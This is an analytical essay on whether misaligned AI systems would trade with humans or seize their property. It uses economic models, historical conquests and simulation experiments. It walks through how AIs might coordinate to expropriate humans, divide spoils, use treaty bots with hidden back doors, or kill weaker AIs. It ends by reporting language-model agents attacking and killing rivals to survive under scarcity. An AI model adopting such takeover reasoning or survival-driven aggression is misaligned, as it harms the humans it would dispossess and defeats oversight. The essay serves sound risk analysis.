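Other economists look for jobs that machines cannot take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour keeps its value however much computing power there is. If the task is merely expensive to automate, labour keeps its value only while computing power is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AIs produce and take responsibility for it. This would matter a great deal to AIs with human customers, but a misaligned system working for itself would need people to check its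 work only if they could do it better than the system could.

### Selling to rival AI systems

With several AI systems to sell to, people could ask for more. Suppose a person's work is worth 20 to system A and 18 to system B. If A were the only buyer, it might pay 5 and gain 15. With B bidding too, A would have to pay about 18 and gain only 2. The competition makes the person much richer, but it also means that A would lose 2 instead of 15 if the trade ended. A would therefore have less reason to refuse if B proposed dividing up human property.

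Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AIs as one player, but its payoffs can also show the effect of sharing the spoils. If two AIs attacked together and split the payoff of 5,000, each would get 2,500, and trade would need only 834 bargains to be more attractive than attacking. But an AI that expected its rival to attack alone could not count on those bargains, and might join the attack to get a share.

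People might have more bargaining power if they could help one AI defeat another. Suppose A and B fight over resources worth 1,000 with equal chances, but human help would raise either one's chance of winning to 55 percent. Getting that help rather than losing it to the rival would be worth 100 to each of them, since it would mean a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 45. During the first years, when people still run the chip factories and power stations, their help could add much more than 5 points.

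A and B could avoid paying by agreeing that neither would accept human help, which would leave their chances equal. If they did not trust each other to keep that promise, one of them might seize or destroy the power stations to deny them to its rival, so offering help could get people attacked. Humans would also struggle to bargain as a group, because a boycott by most electricity companies would fail if a few kept selling.

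### How long people would have something to sell

For now, AI systems depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Robots could end that dependence fairly quickly. If production of humanoid robots kept growing at its present rate, it would reach a billion a year in eight years. But robots that can walk around a chip factory may still be unable to run it, so people might keep the most skilled physical jobs for longer.

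The number of chips may limit how much mental work AIs can do. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second. That capacity would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match eight billion brains, depending on how much computation a brain performs. If an AI needed only a thousandth as much computation as a brain to do the same work, matching them would take ten fewer doublings.

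Rising wages might not mean that people are safe. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold, after which they would suddenly collapse. Workers could be earning more than ever shortly before AI systems stopped needing them.

People could also sell land and minerals, which might become more valuable as machines multiplied. But Salib and Goldstein point out that this trade would last only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Owners could rent out their land instead. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect many people to live on rent and dividends after their wages collapse. That income would depend on whether AI systems respected the property of owners who produced nothing.

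## Whether dividing human property would endanger the AIs' own

People who produced nothing might still keep their land if taking it made every other owner less safe. AI systems would own things too, such as chips and power stations, and would want rules to protect that property from rivals. Several writers argue that AIs could not rob humans without weakening the same rules. If so, the added danger to an AI's own holdings (D in the condition for taking) could outweigh what it gained from the taking, even after trade with humans had become worthless.

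### The fear of being next

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asks why working people don't kill retirees instead of supporting them. He answers that organising this would take a lot of effort, so the victims would need to own a lot to make it worthwhile. As in his example of a revolt of short people, each participant would also have to fear being a victim in the next round. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are especially hard to rob, because they hear about the plan early and can retaliate or suggest other victims. Hanson therefore wants robots to live under the same laws as people. He thinks that if robots gained power gradually under those laws, they would have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate everyone over 100.

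Katja Grace explained in 2010 how such a law might hold. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong try to dominate the weak. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over members who hold most of the group's power without alerting those who would punish the plot, and a larger plot is easier to notice. On this account, humans could be very weak and still safe if enough powerful agents upheld the law.

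Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, extends the argument to a world in which people live entirely on rent and dividends. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, his does not require AIs to want human labour. His main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about a trillion dollars, or roughly $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't take Alaskans' property without consent or payment mainly because nobody would then feel that their own property was secure, and people would stop working and investing.

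Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an outcome parties settle on because each expects the others to. He wants AIs to have the right to own property and earn wages, so that they would lose something if the system collapsed.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), doubts that the Alaskan case carries over, because Alaskans own guns and would fight back, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. AIs that did all the useful work might see little resemblance between themselves and humans who did none.

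### How much danger would be enough

We can weigh the danger of the precedent in the same way as the risk of a failed seizure. Suppose ten equally rich AIs own 99 percent of everything and humans own 1 percent. If the AIs take the humans' share and split it equally, each one's holdings rise from 9.9 percent of the total to 10 percent. Ignoring any resources lost in the seizure, an AI that wants only to maximize its expected holdings gains only if the precedent adds less than a 1 percent chance of later losing everything. More generally, if the AIs divide the spoils in proportion to their wealth, they gain only if this added chance is smaller than the human share of all property.

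Fear of the precedent protects people less the more they own. If people still owned 30 percent of the economy through land and shares, the AIs would accept almost a 30 percent chance of ruin to get it. The protection will therefore be weakest in the first years, when people will own the most.

AIs might also take human property without setting a precedent that threatens their own. If they controlled the legislature, they could tax land so heavily that only its most productive users could afford to keep it. *on owning galaxies*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an advanced AI could get people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. An AI that could pay the tax and understand the contract would have little to fear from either method.

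### One AI, or only the best coordinators

Assadi recognises that his argument fails if the AIs can easily settle on another rule about who may own property, and he considers three. Under the first, a single superintelligence owns everything. It would have no reason to worry about setting a precedent, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

He thinks this could happen if AI improved itself so quickly that one system got far ahead of all the others. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress gradually dies out. Assadi puts the chance that *r* has recently been above 1 at perhaps 50 percent. But he gives such rapid self-improvement only a 5 to 10 percent chance, because the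 AIs would have to rely on existing chips and generate all their own data.

He also expects AIs to join the human economy gradually because their abilities are so uneven. In the essay, last edited in January 2026, he notes that the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Such examples go out of date quickly, though AIs' abilities could remain uneven in other ways.

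The rivalry between AI systems might not last. One system could win a war, or several could merge, as the American and Chinese systems effectively do in *AI 2027* when they design a joint successor. The remaining system would have no rivals to reassure, so this protection would end with the rivalry.

In Assadi's second alternative, only AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating would have property. If they could act as one, they would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a bargain, because they may be unable to prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, or to commit to keeping a promise. AIs will probably be better than people at solving these problems, but he doubts they will disappear.

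A smaller advantage in coordination doesn't necessarily lead to theft either. Assadi points out that Amazon uses legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach could hardly understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. But both live under a government stronger than Amazon. If the strongest AIs also ran the courts and the police, the ice-cream seller's safety would be much weaker evidence of ours.

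Filan thinks AIs might make a leap in coordination like the one language gave humans, and might then see us as we see ants. He suggests that accurately simulating a potential partner could be one such advance. Assadi replies that some AIs would also miss the next leap, and that those AIs would have a reason to protect humans. This is a good reply if the AIs left behind are strong enough to affect the outcome.

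### A line between AIs and humans

The third alternative is to let only AIs own property, because they are AIs. Assadi answers that most ways of dividing the world into two groups do not lead to war, and he sees no reason why the sides should be AIs and humans rather than mixed alliances of both. He does think the division between AIs and humans would be more obvious if people gave AIs no rights, since all AIs would then share a grievance.

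Grace warned in 2010 about the danger of a clear line between AIs and humans. An obvious boundary lets the stronger side coordinate without a risky conspiracy, because each member already expects the others to join. If no other division is as clear, AIs can also rob humans and expect the robbing to stop there. She thought people would be safer with a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and that separate laws for humans and robots would be a terrible idea.

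Her counterpoint weakens Assadi's argument more than the other two alternatives do, because it accepts that AIs need property rights among themselves. *on owning galaxies* likewise argues that AIs might well agree to respect one another's property, but that humans would not be parties to the agreement. People have maintained similar exclusions before. For generations, courts in the American South protected white people's property while treating enslaved Black people as property.

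The danger to the AIs' own property depends largely on what other AIs conclude from a seizure. In the AXRP interview, Filan proposes that AIs could cut out everyone who does nothing useful. Assadi replies by imagining weak, medium and strong AIs. The weak ones still have jobs, but better models will eventually make them obsolete, and they will then be living on their savings, as humans are. So they would not want a rule that takes property from anyone who does nothing useful.

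That argument is persuasive against Filan's rule but weaker against Grace's. Because an AI can become useless but not human, a rule that singled out humans would threaten no AIs, provided they believed the stronger ones would stick to it. Suppose a weak AI is 90 percent sure that the strong ones mean to rob only humans, and has a 50 percent chance of losing everything if they mean to rob anyone weak. Its added risk of losing everything is then 5 percent. By the earlier calculation, it would help rob humans who owned 30 percent of everything, but not humans who owned 1 percent.

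Assadi's reply also depends on AIs expecting to become obsolete. Filan points out that engineers might design AIs to be easy to upgrade, or that progress might eventually stop. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thinks this would be harder, since nobody designed the human brain for it. Assadi argues that people would only have to remain able to participate, even if upgrading them cost much more.

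They then consider a group of AIs that will never be obsolete and make up 60 percent of the workforce, with weaker AIs making up the rest. The top group doesn't fear being next, but Assadi thinks it might still hold back, because the weaker AIs could respond to a seizure by striking or demanding higher wages. Filan replies that the top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which conquerors of Alaska could not do with Alaskans. Assadi says the weaker AIs might then destroy their own computers, leaving nothing to capture. Small models may also always be the cheapest for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the top AIs would have to build replacements for the ones they killed. This last point is the strongest, because it gives the weaker AIs lasting bargaining power even if their threat to destroy themselves isn't credible. But it protects humans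 only if the weaker AIs see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

People's treatment of animals is some evidence about whether agents reason this way. Filan notes that humans could stop killing pigs in the hope of setting a good example for future AIs, but they don't. Assadi responds that animals don't respect the rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them. AIs, by contrast, would know from the beginning that stronger AIs were coming. Yet most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian, according to Filan, even though they know the argument well. However, one person's diet sets much less of a precedent than seizing all human property would.

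### Three AIs and a weak fourth party

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models power struggles in dictatorships and helps to show when a group can safely remove a weak member. Each party has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half the total can remove everyone else. The survivors share the available resources in proportion to their power, so each would like to belong to the weakest group that can win. But because nobody can make a binding promise, the survivors may turn on one another next. A group is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of its power.

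Suppose AIs A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Applying the model to AI systems is this reference's own step, not that of Acemoglu and his colleagues. No AI has more than half of the total of 12, so none can win alone. Any pair could remove the third, but the pair would not last:

| Pair | Combined power | Half of it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 3.5 | B, with 4, removes A |
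| A and C | 8 | 4 | C, with 5, removes A |
| B and C | 9 | 4.5 | C, with 5, removes B |

The weaker member of each pair can see this coming and refuses to join, so all three AIs survive.

Now add humans with a power of 0.5. The total is 12.5, and a winning group needs more than 6.25. One AI and the humans have at most 5.5 between them, which is too little. Two AIs have enough, but the pairs break up as before. Adding the humans to a pair doesn't save it:

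- A, B and humans have 7.5, and B's 4 is more than half.
- A, C and humans have 8.5, and C's 5 is more than half.
- B, C and humans have 9.5, and C's 5 is still more than half.

The only stable group that can win is all three AIs together. They remove the humans, and afterwards, as before, no pair can safely turn on the third. Each AI knows it will not be next, even though none of them trusts the others, so in this example the precedent does not endanger any of them.

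The AIs gain little, however. C's share rises from 40 percent of the total to 41.7 percent. If the seizure reduced total output by more than 4 percent, it would leave every AI worse off.

Humans would do much better with a power of 1.5. A, B and the humans would then have 8.5 together, and B's 4 is less than half of that, so B could not overpower the other two. Any two of them could overpower the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker would refuse. This makes the group stable, and no weaker stable group can win. A and B therefore side with the humans and remove C, the strongest AI. A gets 35 percent, compared with 25 percent in an alliance of the three AIs.

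Something like Assadi's argument applies if there are only two AIs, with powers of 4 and 5, and humans again have 1.5. The stronger AI has less than half the total of 10.5. If the two AIs removed the humans, the stronger one would have more than half of what remained and could remove the weaker one too. The weaker AI protects the humans because it would be next. But its reason is the balance of power, which would be the same even if nobody cared about precedent.

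The model omits production, binding agreements and reputation, all of which matter to the argument about property. It doesn't account for lost harvests or idle factories, and betraying an ally makes nobody less trustworthy. It also keeps each party's power fixed. If C took enough human property to raise its power from 5 to 8, it would have more than half of the new total of 15 and could remove A and B. The AIs would therefore have to divide human property so that none of them became strong enough to dominate.

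*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) models production, which the coalition example leaves out. In its market, people trade voluntarily and public authorities enforce property rights. In its jungle, the powerful decide what the weak must hand over, and people choose their occupations before they learn how powerful they will be. If people have the same occupations in both, the market produces at least as much total value as the jungle. This also holds when people choose their own occupations, provided every occupation in the jungle is available in the market and nobody can move prices by changing what they do. If everyone is identical, nobody prefers a jungle in which all choose the same occupation to the market.

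AIs of similar strength that didn't know which of them would end up strongest would therefore have good reason to want property rights. But they would know that humans were the weakest. Carbajal and colleagues compare a market and a jungle that contain the same people, whereas rival AIs might want a market among themselves and a jungle for humans. A few very large AIs could also move prices, which would violate the second condition.

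Assadi's evidence about production has a similar gap. He says in the interview that Soviet industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, but they took that property from people who were running the economy. If AIs took land from humans who merely collected the rent, output would fall only if other AIs worked less for fear of losing their own property.

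### Treaties that AIs could verify

The fear of being next depends on AIs being unable to make binding promises. Some people expect AIs to overcome this by inspecting one another's code or by jointly designing an AI to enforce their agreement, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. He doubts both solutions because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, one party could hide a back door in the treaty bot, and a less sophisticated party might not be able to check the bot.

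If such treaties did work, they would make it safer to rob humans. In the earlier example of two AIs bargaining over human property worth 100, the added danger made up 40 of their combined cost of 92. A treaty that allowed the AIs to rob humans but never each other could remove that 40, which would raise their combined gain from 8 to 48.

Treaties would also make it safer for AIs to rob other AIs. In the coalition example with humans at 0.5, B could promise never to remove A. Together A and B have 7 of the 12.5 units of power, enough to remove both C and the humans. C would have good reason to sign a treaty with A or B first, or to propose one that protected all three AIs.

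Humans could try to join such a treaty too. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models agreements in which the members of a coalition fix the division of the proceeds when they sign, then act as a single player and never revisit the division. If real treaties worked like this, people who signed while AIs still needed their power stations and chip factories would keep their share after their work became worthless. But according to the paper, allowing members to renegotiate would probably change its results about whether everyone ends up in one coalition.

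A treaty could bind AIs to spare humans as firmly as it could bind them to divide human property. This would help most if each AI preferred peace but expected a rival to strike first. Filan worries that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating someone, and that one seizure could set off others. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would expropriate someone is 39 percent. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another, and a treaty could oblige them to do so.

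In the example with a gain of 48, the AIs would want something in return for peace. Suppose humans gave them 48 of the 100 units of property. The AIs would then have no reason to seize the remaining 52, because doing so would cost them 30, plus 22 in lost trade. But if better robots later cut the cost of seizing from 30 to 10, the AIs would gain 20 by breaking the deal. Humans would need a promise that held even then, but they would be the party least able to check the treaty bot for back doors.

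Humans might have to rely on rival AIs to detect attacks on human property. If a treaty made such an attack a breach of the AIs' guarantees to one another, every AI would have a reason to watch for one. The treaty would deliberately remove the line between AIs and humans that Grace warned about. The AIs might agree to this if humans paid them, or if one of them cared slightly about people and was willing to bargain for their protection.

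Partly reliable treaties could be worse for humans than no treaties at all. AIs might trust a treaty for the few months it took to seize and divide human property, and then rely on a balance of power like the one between A, B and C. But a promise to spare people would have to hold for as long as people owned anything.

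## Historical evidence on trading with people or taking their land

For almost a century after independence, American settlers repeatedly wanted land that Native American nations held, and they could buy it or fight for it, which is the choice that the condition for taking describes. Elsewhere, conquerors often left people on their land and took furs, taxes or labour from them. Their choice depended largely on whether they needed those people to get what they wanted.

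### Buying and fighting on the American frontier

Anderson and McChesney (1994) argued in *Raid or Trade?* that war is expensive, so both sides can usually gain by agreeing on how to divide the land. They fight if a deal is too hard to negotiate or if they disagree badly about who would win.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to either side. The settlers think they have a 75 percent chance of winning a war for it, but the tribe thinks its own chance is 60 percent. A war would cost the tribe 20. It would cost the settlers 30 if they did the fighting, but only 5 if taxpayers paid for an army to fight for them.

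| | Settlers fight | Army fights |
|---|---|---|
| What the settlers expect from war | 75 − 30 = 45 | 75 − 5 = 70 |
| What the tribe expects from war | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Total | 85 | 110 |

If the settlers have to do their own fighting, an equal split of the land gives both sides more than they expect from war. If an army fights for the settlers, they expect 70 from war and the tribe expects 40. No split of 100 can give both sides that much, so they go to war over a disagreement they could otherwise have settled.

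The record roughly fits this account. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped. Settlers had mostly fought for themselves or relied on local militias until the United States created a standing army for its war with Mexico in the 1840s.

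But other things changed at the same time. The white population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. The frontier also reached the Great Plains. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, bargaining was harder there because nomadic bison hunters had less clearly defined land rights than the farming tribes of the East. The number of treaties is also a poor measure of peace, because some nations signed under threat. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 partly because the House of Representatives resented land deals that only the Senate could approve.

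Acadia, in what is now Atlantic Canada, provides some separate evidence that it matters who pays for a war. In *Trade or raid*, Candela and Geloso (2020) describe how French colonists there lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until the British deported the colonists in 1755. The Acadians had almost no government to fight for them. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and French taxpayers bore the cost of the campaign against the Mohawks. But the Acadians mostly farmed salt marshes that they had drained themselves, so they also had less reason to fight over land.

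The United States built up its army to fight Mexico and then the Confederacy, and afterwards used it against the Plains nations. AI systems that armed themselves against one another would also have weapons and robots that they could turn on humans with little extra effort. Rivalry could therefore lower C, the cost of seizing human property, even if no system armed itself for use against humans.

Having an army also lets settlers pay less for land in a peaceful sale. Suppose the tribe in the example agrees that its chance of winning is only 25 percent. The two sides can then reach a deal whether or not the settlers have an army, but the tribe can get at most 55 if the settlers must fight themselves and 30 if they have an army. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the American government used its military strength to pay less for Native American land.

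In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) object to treating raiding and trading as alternatives. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and full-scale war follows if the Indigenous people refuse it. Settlers use violence early, for instance by making threats or driving away game, so that they can pay less later.

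The Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. That was less than 6 cents an acre. The government was charging settlers at least $1.25 an acre at the time, and it then failed to pay the Sioux what it had promised. So even if AI systems had long paid for human land, that would not prove that the owners had been free to refuse.

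### Furs, farms and rival empires

The fur trade gave Europeans a reason to leave Native Americans on their land. Native trappers knew where to find beaver and how to travel in winter, and they would have been hard to replace. The economist Jennifer Roback, quoted by the Independent Institute, observed that this trade was profitable for the English and that war was costly.

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670, claimed a huge part of what is now Canada. For most of two centuries it ran a string of fur-trading posts and left the rest of the territory to the people who lived there. In 1870 the territory passed to the Canadian government, which wanted to settle the prairies with wheat farmers, who did not need trappers. From 1871 the government made treaties that confined the prairie nations to reserves.

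Even people with valuable skills may not get to trade freely. In the eighteenth century, Russian fur traders in the Aleutian Islands needed Aleut hunters to catch sea otters because few Russians could. The traders often took hostages from Aleut villages to force the men to hunt. The hunters' skill gave the Russians a reason to keep them alive, but not to pay them a fair price.

Rivalry between empires helped Native Americans for a time. Many Native nations could threaten to side with France against Britain, until France gave up its claims in the region in 1763. The United States later feared that these nations might join a European enemy, and by 1790 its government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that it would be cheaper to send troops against trespassing settlers than to fight the wars they provoked. Native nations lost much of their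 bargaining power as the threat from Europe receded. Rival AI systems might value human allies in the same way, but only while human help could affect the outcome of their rivalry.

### The Cherokee, India and Tasmania

Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property to protect their own. He thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took, and notes that neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors seized everything. He discusses three other conquests in more detail.

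Jefferson wanted the Cherokee to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest without suffering. Assadi says this policy was working well until President Andrew Jackson abandoned it in the 1830s and sent the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames the removal on racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that it also hurt Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers.

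The Cherokee had become productive farmers. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found that most households grew more food than they needed. But according to *Cherokee Removal*, their success made Georgia more determined to remove them because it showed that they meant to stay. The discovery of gold on their land in 1829 added to the pressure.

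Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, estimated that the Cherokee's largest loss was land for which they received no payment, followed by lost harvests. American taxpayers bore about 44 percent of the total social cost. Removal could therefore have been a net loss for the country and still have profited the Georgians who got the farms. Those Georgians could work the land themselves or force enslaved people to do it, so they had little need for the Cherokee. In Michigan, where settlers had less interest in the land, officials also urged Native Americans to move west, but only 651 of about 8,000 did.

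The case is also relevant to D, the danger that taking others' property poses to the taker's own property. Other tribes may well have trusted the government less after removal, as Assadi claims, but white Americans did not lose confidence in their own property rights. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that no country loved property more keenly than the United States. This supports Grace's warning that a clear line between two groups lets one rob the other without feeling threatened.

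British India fits Assadi's argument better. He points out that the British did not confiscate all the property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Princes still ruled about two-fifths of the territory at independence. The British had good reason for restraint. They were a tiny minority who relied on Indian soldiers and officials, and their main source of revenue was a tax on farmland, which they could not have collected without farmers.

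Farmers who kept their land were not always left enough to live on. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, when the East India Company, a British trading firm, controlled the province's taxes. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor in Bengal, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the people had died, a figure later historians have questioned. Yet he also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

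Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which seizing everything clearly served the conqueror's interests. He says negotiation was impossible because the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds disagrees. In the early 1830s the colony's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the surviving bands to stop fighting, and Reynolds argues that they did so in return for promises, which the government broke. It kept them on Flinders Island, where most died. Their descendants, and those of women who had lived with seal hunters, still form a community.

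Force had been much less effective than Robinson's promises. In 1830 the colony sent some 2,200 men across the island in a long line to drive the Aboriginal Tasmanians out of the settled districts, but the men captured only two people. The colony could have kept its promises, but it had little reason to. Settlers wanted the grasslands for sheep and had convicts to work as shepherds. Earlier seal hunters had relied on Aboriginal women's hunting skills, and some bargained with the women's communities while others kidnapped the women.

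### What Germany took from occupied Europe

A conqueror can also take a country's output while leaving most of its people in their homes and jobs. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) argues that this works in modern industrial societies if the occupier is ruthless. Other scholars had expected nationalist resistance to make such conquests unprofitable. Liberman thought industry made people easier to control, because city workers depend on wages, coal and food that an occupier can cut off.

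Occupied countries met 28.6 percent of the cost of Germany's war in the Second World War, including booty and forced labour, according to Hein Klemann's *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe* (2020). Western Europe's economy was 86 percent as large as Germany's, and would have supplied about 40 percent of the cost if Germany had exploited it as intensively as its own. Klemann's figures imply that Western Europe supplied about 18 percent, not counting booty and forced labour. That is a little under half of what it would have supplied at Germany's own rate. This is close to Liberman's estimate, reported in Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), that an unwilling subject country is worth about half as much as a committed ally.

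In Eastern Europe, by contrast, Germany's armies plundered food and rounded up workers, and its leaders wanted the farmland for German settlers. The occupiers refused rations to people whose work was of no use to Germany.

| | Western Europe | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person before the war, in 1990 dollars | 4,593 | 2,161 |
| Contribution to Germany per person, in reichsmarks | 1,170 | 90 |
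| Deaths among non-Jewish civilians | 0.6% | 6.7% |

These contribution figures exclude booty and forced labour. Even if all of that had come from the East, each person in the West would still have contributed more than three times as much as each person in the East. Nazi racism accounts for much of the difference in treatment, but Germany also gave Czechs higher rations than other occupied peoples to keep Czech factories running. Seizing workers was wasteful by comparison, because for every person Germany took from Western Europe from 1942 on, two went into hiding.

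The political scientist Stephen Brooks replied to Liberman in 1999 that conquest had become less profitable because companies now spread the stages of production across many countries, so capturing one country might yield only part of a supply chain. This is a good argument against seizing Taiwan's chip factories alone, but it would not apply to AI systems that could seize the whole chain and run it together. Danchev, who reviewed Liberman's book for Times Higher Education, objected that conquest provokes other states to join forces against the conqueror, as happened to Germany in both world wars. For AI systems, that danger depends on whether the division leaves out any powerful system.

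Occupied Western Europe also shows that a conqueror can seize people's property and still get their work. If an AI system did the same, the trade it gave up (T) would be much smaller than the value of people's work.

### When rulers seize labour instead

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, asked why Russia's peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a century later. The state needed soldiers and gave them estates in return for their service. But land was so plentiful that peasants could leave and farm elsewhere, so a landowner had to offer them nearly everything they produced. Landowners could live off the peasants' work only after the government forbade the peasants to leave. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist in pairs, but all three can never exist together.

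As a population grows, labour gets cheaper. Eventually a free worker costs little more than a slave, and owning people "becomes pointless", in Domar's words. Income then comes from land. He also mentions sheep, which need a lot of land but few shepherds. In sixteenth-century England, landowners expanded sheep farming, displacing crops and the people who had grown them.

VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* presents the Black Death as the main objection to Domar's theory that scarce labour leads to serfdom. The plague made labour scarce across Europe after 1348, yet serfdom declined in the West because peasants could find better terms on vacant farms. Domar admitted that his theory could not explain this without politics, since landowners need a government willing and able to tie peasants down. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie later studied more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in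 1757 and found that landlords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker.

Domar's reasoning can be combined with the other cases in a table. The arrangement is this reference's own.

| | Conqueror needs local people's labour | Conqueror has other labour |
|---|---|---|
| Good land is scarce | Taxes people and leaves them on the land (British India) | Takes the land and removes the people (Tasmania, the Cherokee) |
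| Good land is plentiful | Forces people to work (Russian serfdom) | Has little reason to take land or labour |

The bottom right corner describes AI systems that have capable robots and plenty of empty desert. By Domar's reasoning, they would have no motive to seize land or labour, because both would be plentiful. History offers few clear examples of this combination, and it might not last. Once the machines had filled the good sites, the systems would have a motive to seize land, as Tasmania's sheep farmers did.

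Until robots can replace people, technicians who run chip factories and power stations would be scarce, as peasants were in Russia. Russian landowners competed fiercely for peasants. The richest favoured free movement because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection, while poorer landowners, who served as soldiers, wanted the state to stop peasants from moving. Rival AI systems might split similarly, with the richest willing to bid for human workers and the others pressing for an agreement to stop workers from moving between them.

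### How AI systems would differ from conquerors

Most conquerors needed the people they conquered to farm, pay taxes or help govern. That need protected many lives, though it also led to serfdom and forced labour. AI systems with good enough robots would not need people for any of this, so the gentler conquests, such as British India, are a poor guide to how AI systems would behave. Georgia and Tasmania are closer comparisons, because the settlers there had other workers.

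Conquerors also had the same bodily needs as their victims, so they wanted fertile land with water and a mild climate, where most people already lived. AI systems could use deserts instead, which favours humans as long as empty sites remain.

But conquerors had to live in the countries they took. However badly they treated the inhabitants, they had to keep the air breathable and enough land fit for crops. AI systems would have no such reason to limit the heat and pollution from their factories.

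Settlers also multiplied slowly. The white population of the United States doubled fewer than four times in the 90 years from 1780 to 1870, as the country moved from buying land to taking it by force. An AI economy that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in less than four years, so people would have much less time to use the income from early trade to secure their position.

Many conquering societies contained people who objected. The law that led to the Cherokee's removal passed the US House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, activists who make it easier for Indigenous people to resist reduce the settlers' violence and raise the price they pay. An AI system that cared somewhat about humans could do something similar, for instance by defending a power grid or warning people of an attack. It would help most while its rivals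 still stood to lose a lot by fighting.

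## Experiments with AI agents competing for resources

Researchers can now observe how AI systems behave when someone else holds resources they need. They build a small simulated world, describe it in text to a language model, and simulate whatever action the model chooses. The model can usually take things in these worlds without losing anything, and its goals mostly come from the prompt. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what present models are willing to do than of what later systems will want, or whether seizing human property would benefit them.

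### Attacks under scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid in the style of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for food. The prompt gave the agents no goal. They used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and died if they ran out. They could gather energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take what it had.

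When energy was plentiful in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation of up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked over 1,000 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami plotted these attacks over time but gave no overall rate. To test extreme scarcity, they put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. They also repeated this test with a sentence added to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. Their reported percentages are consistent with six trials per model with each prompt.

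| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |

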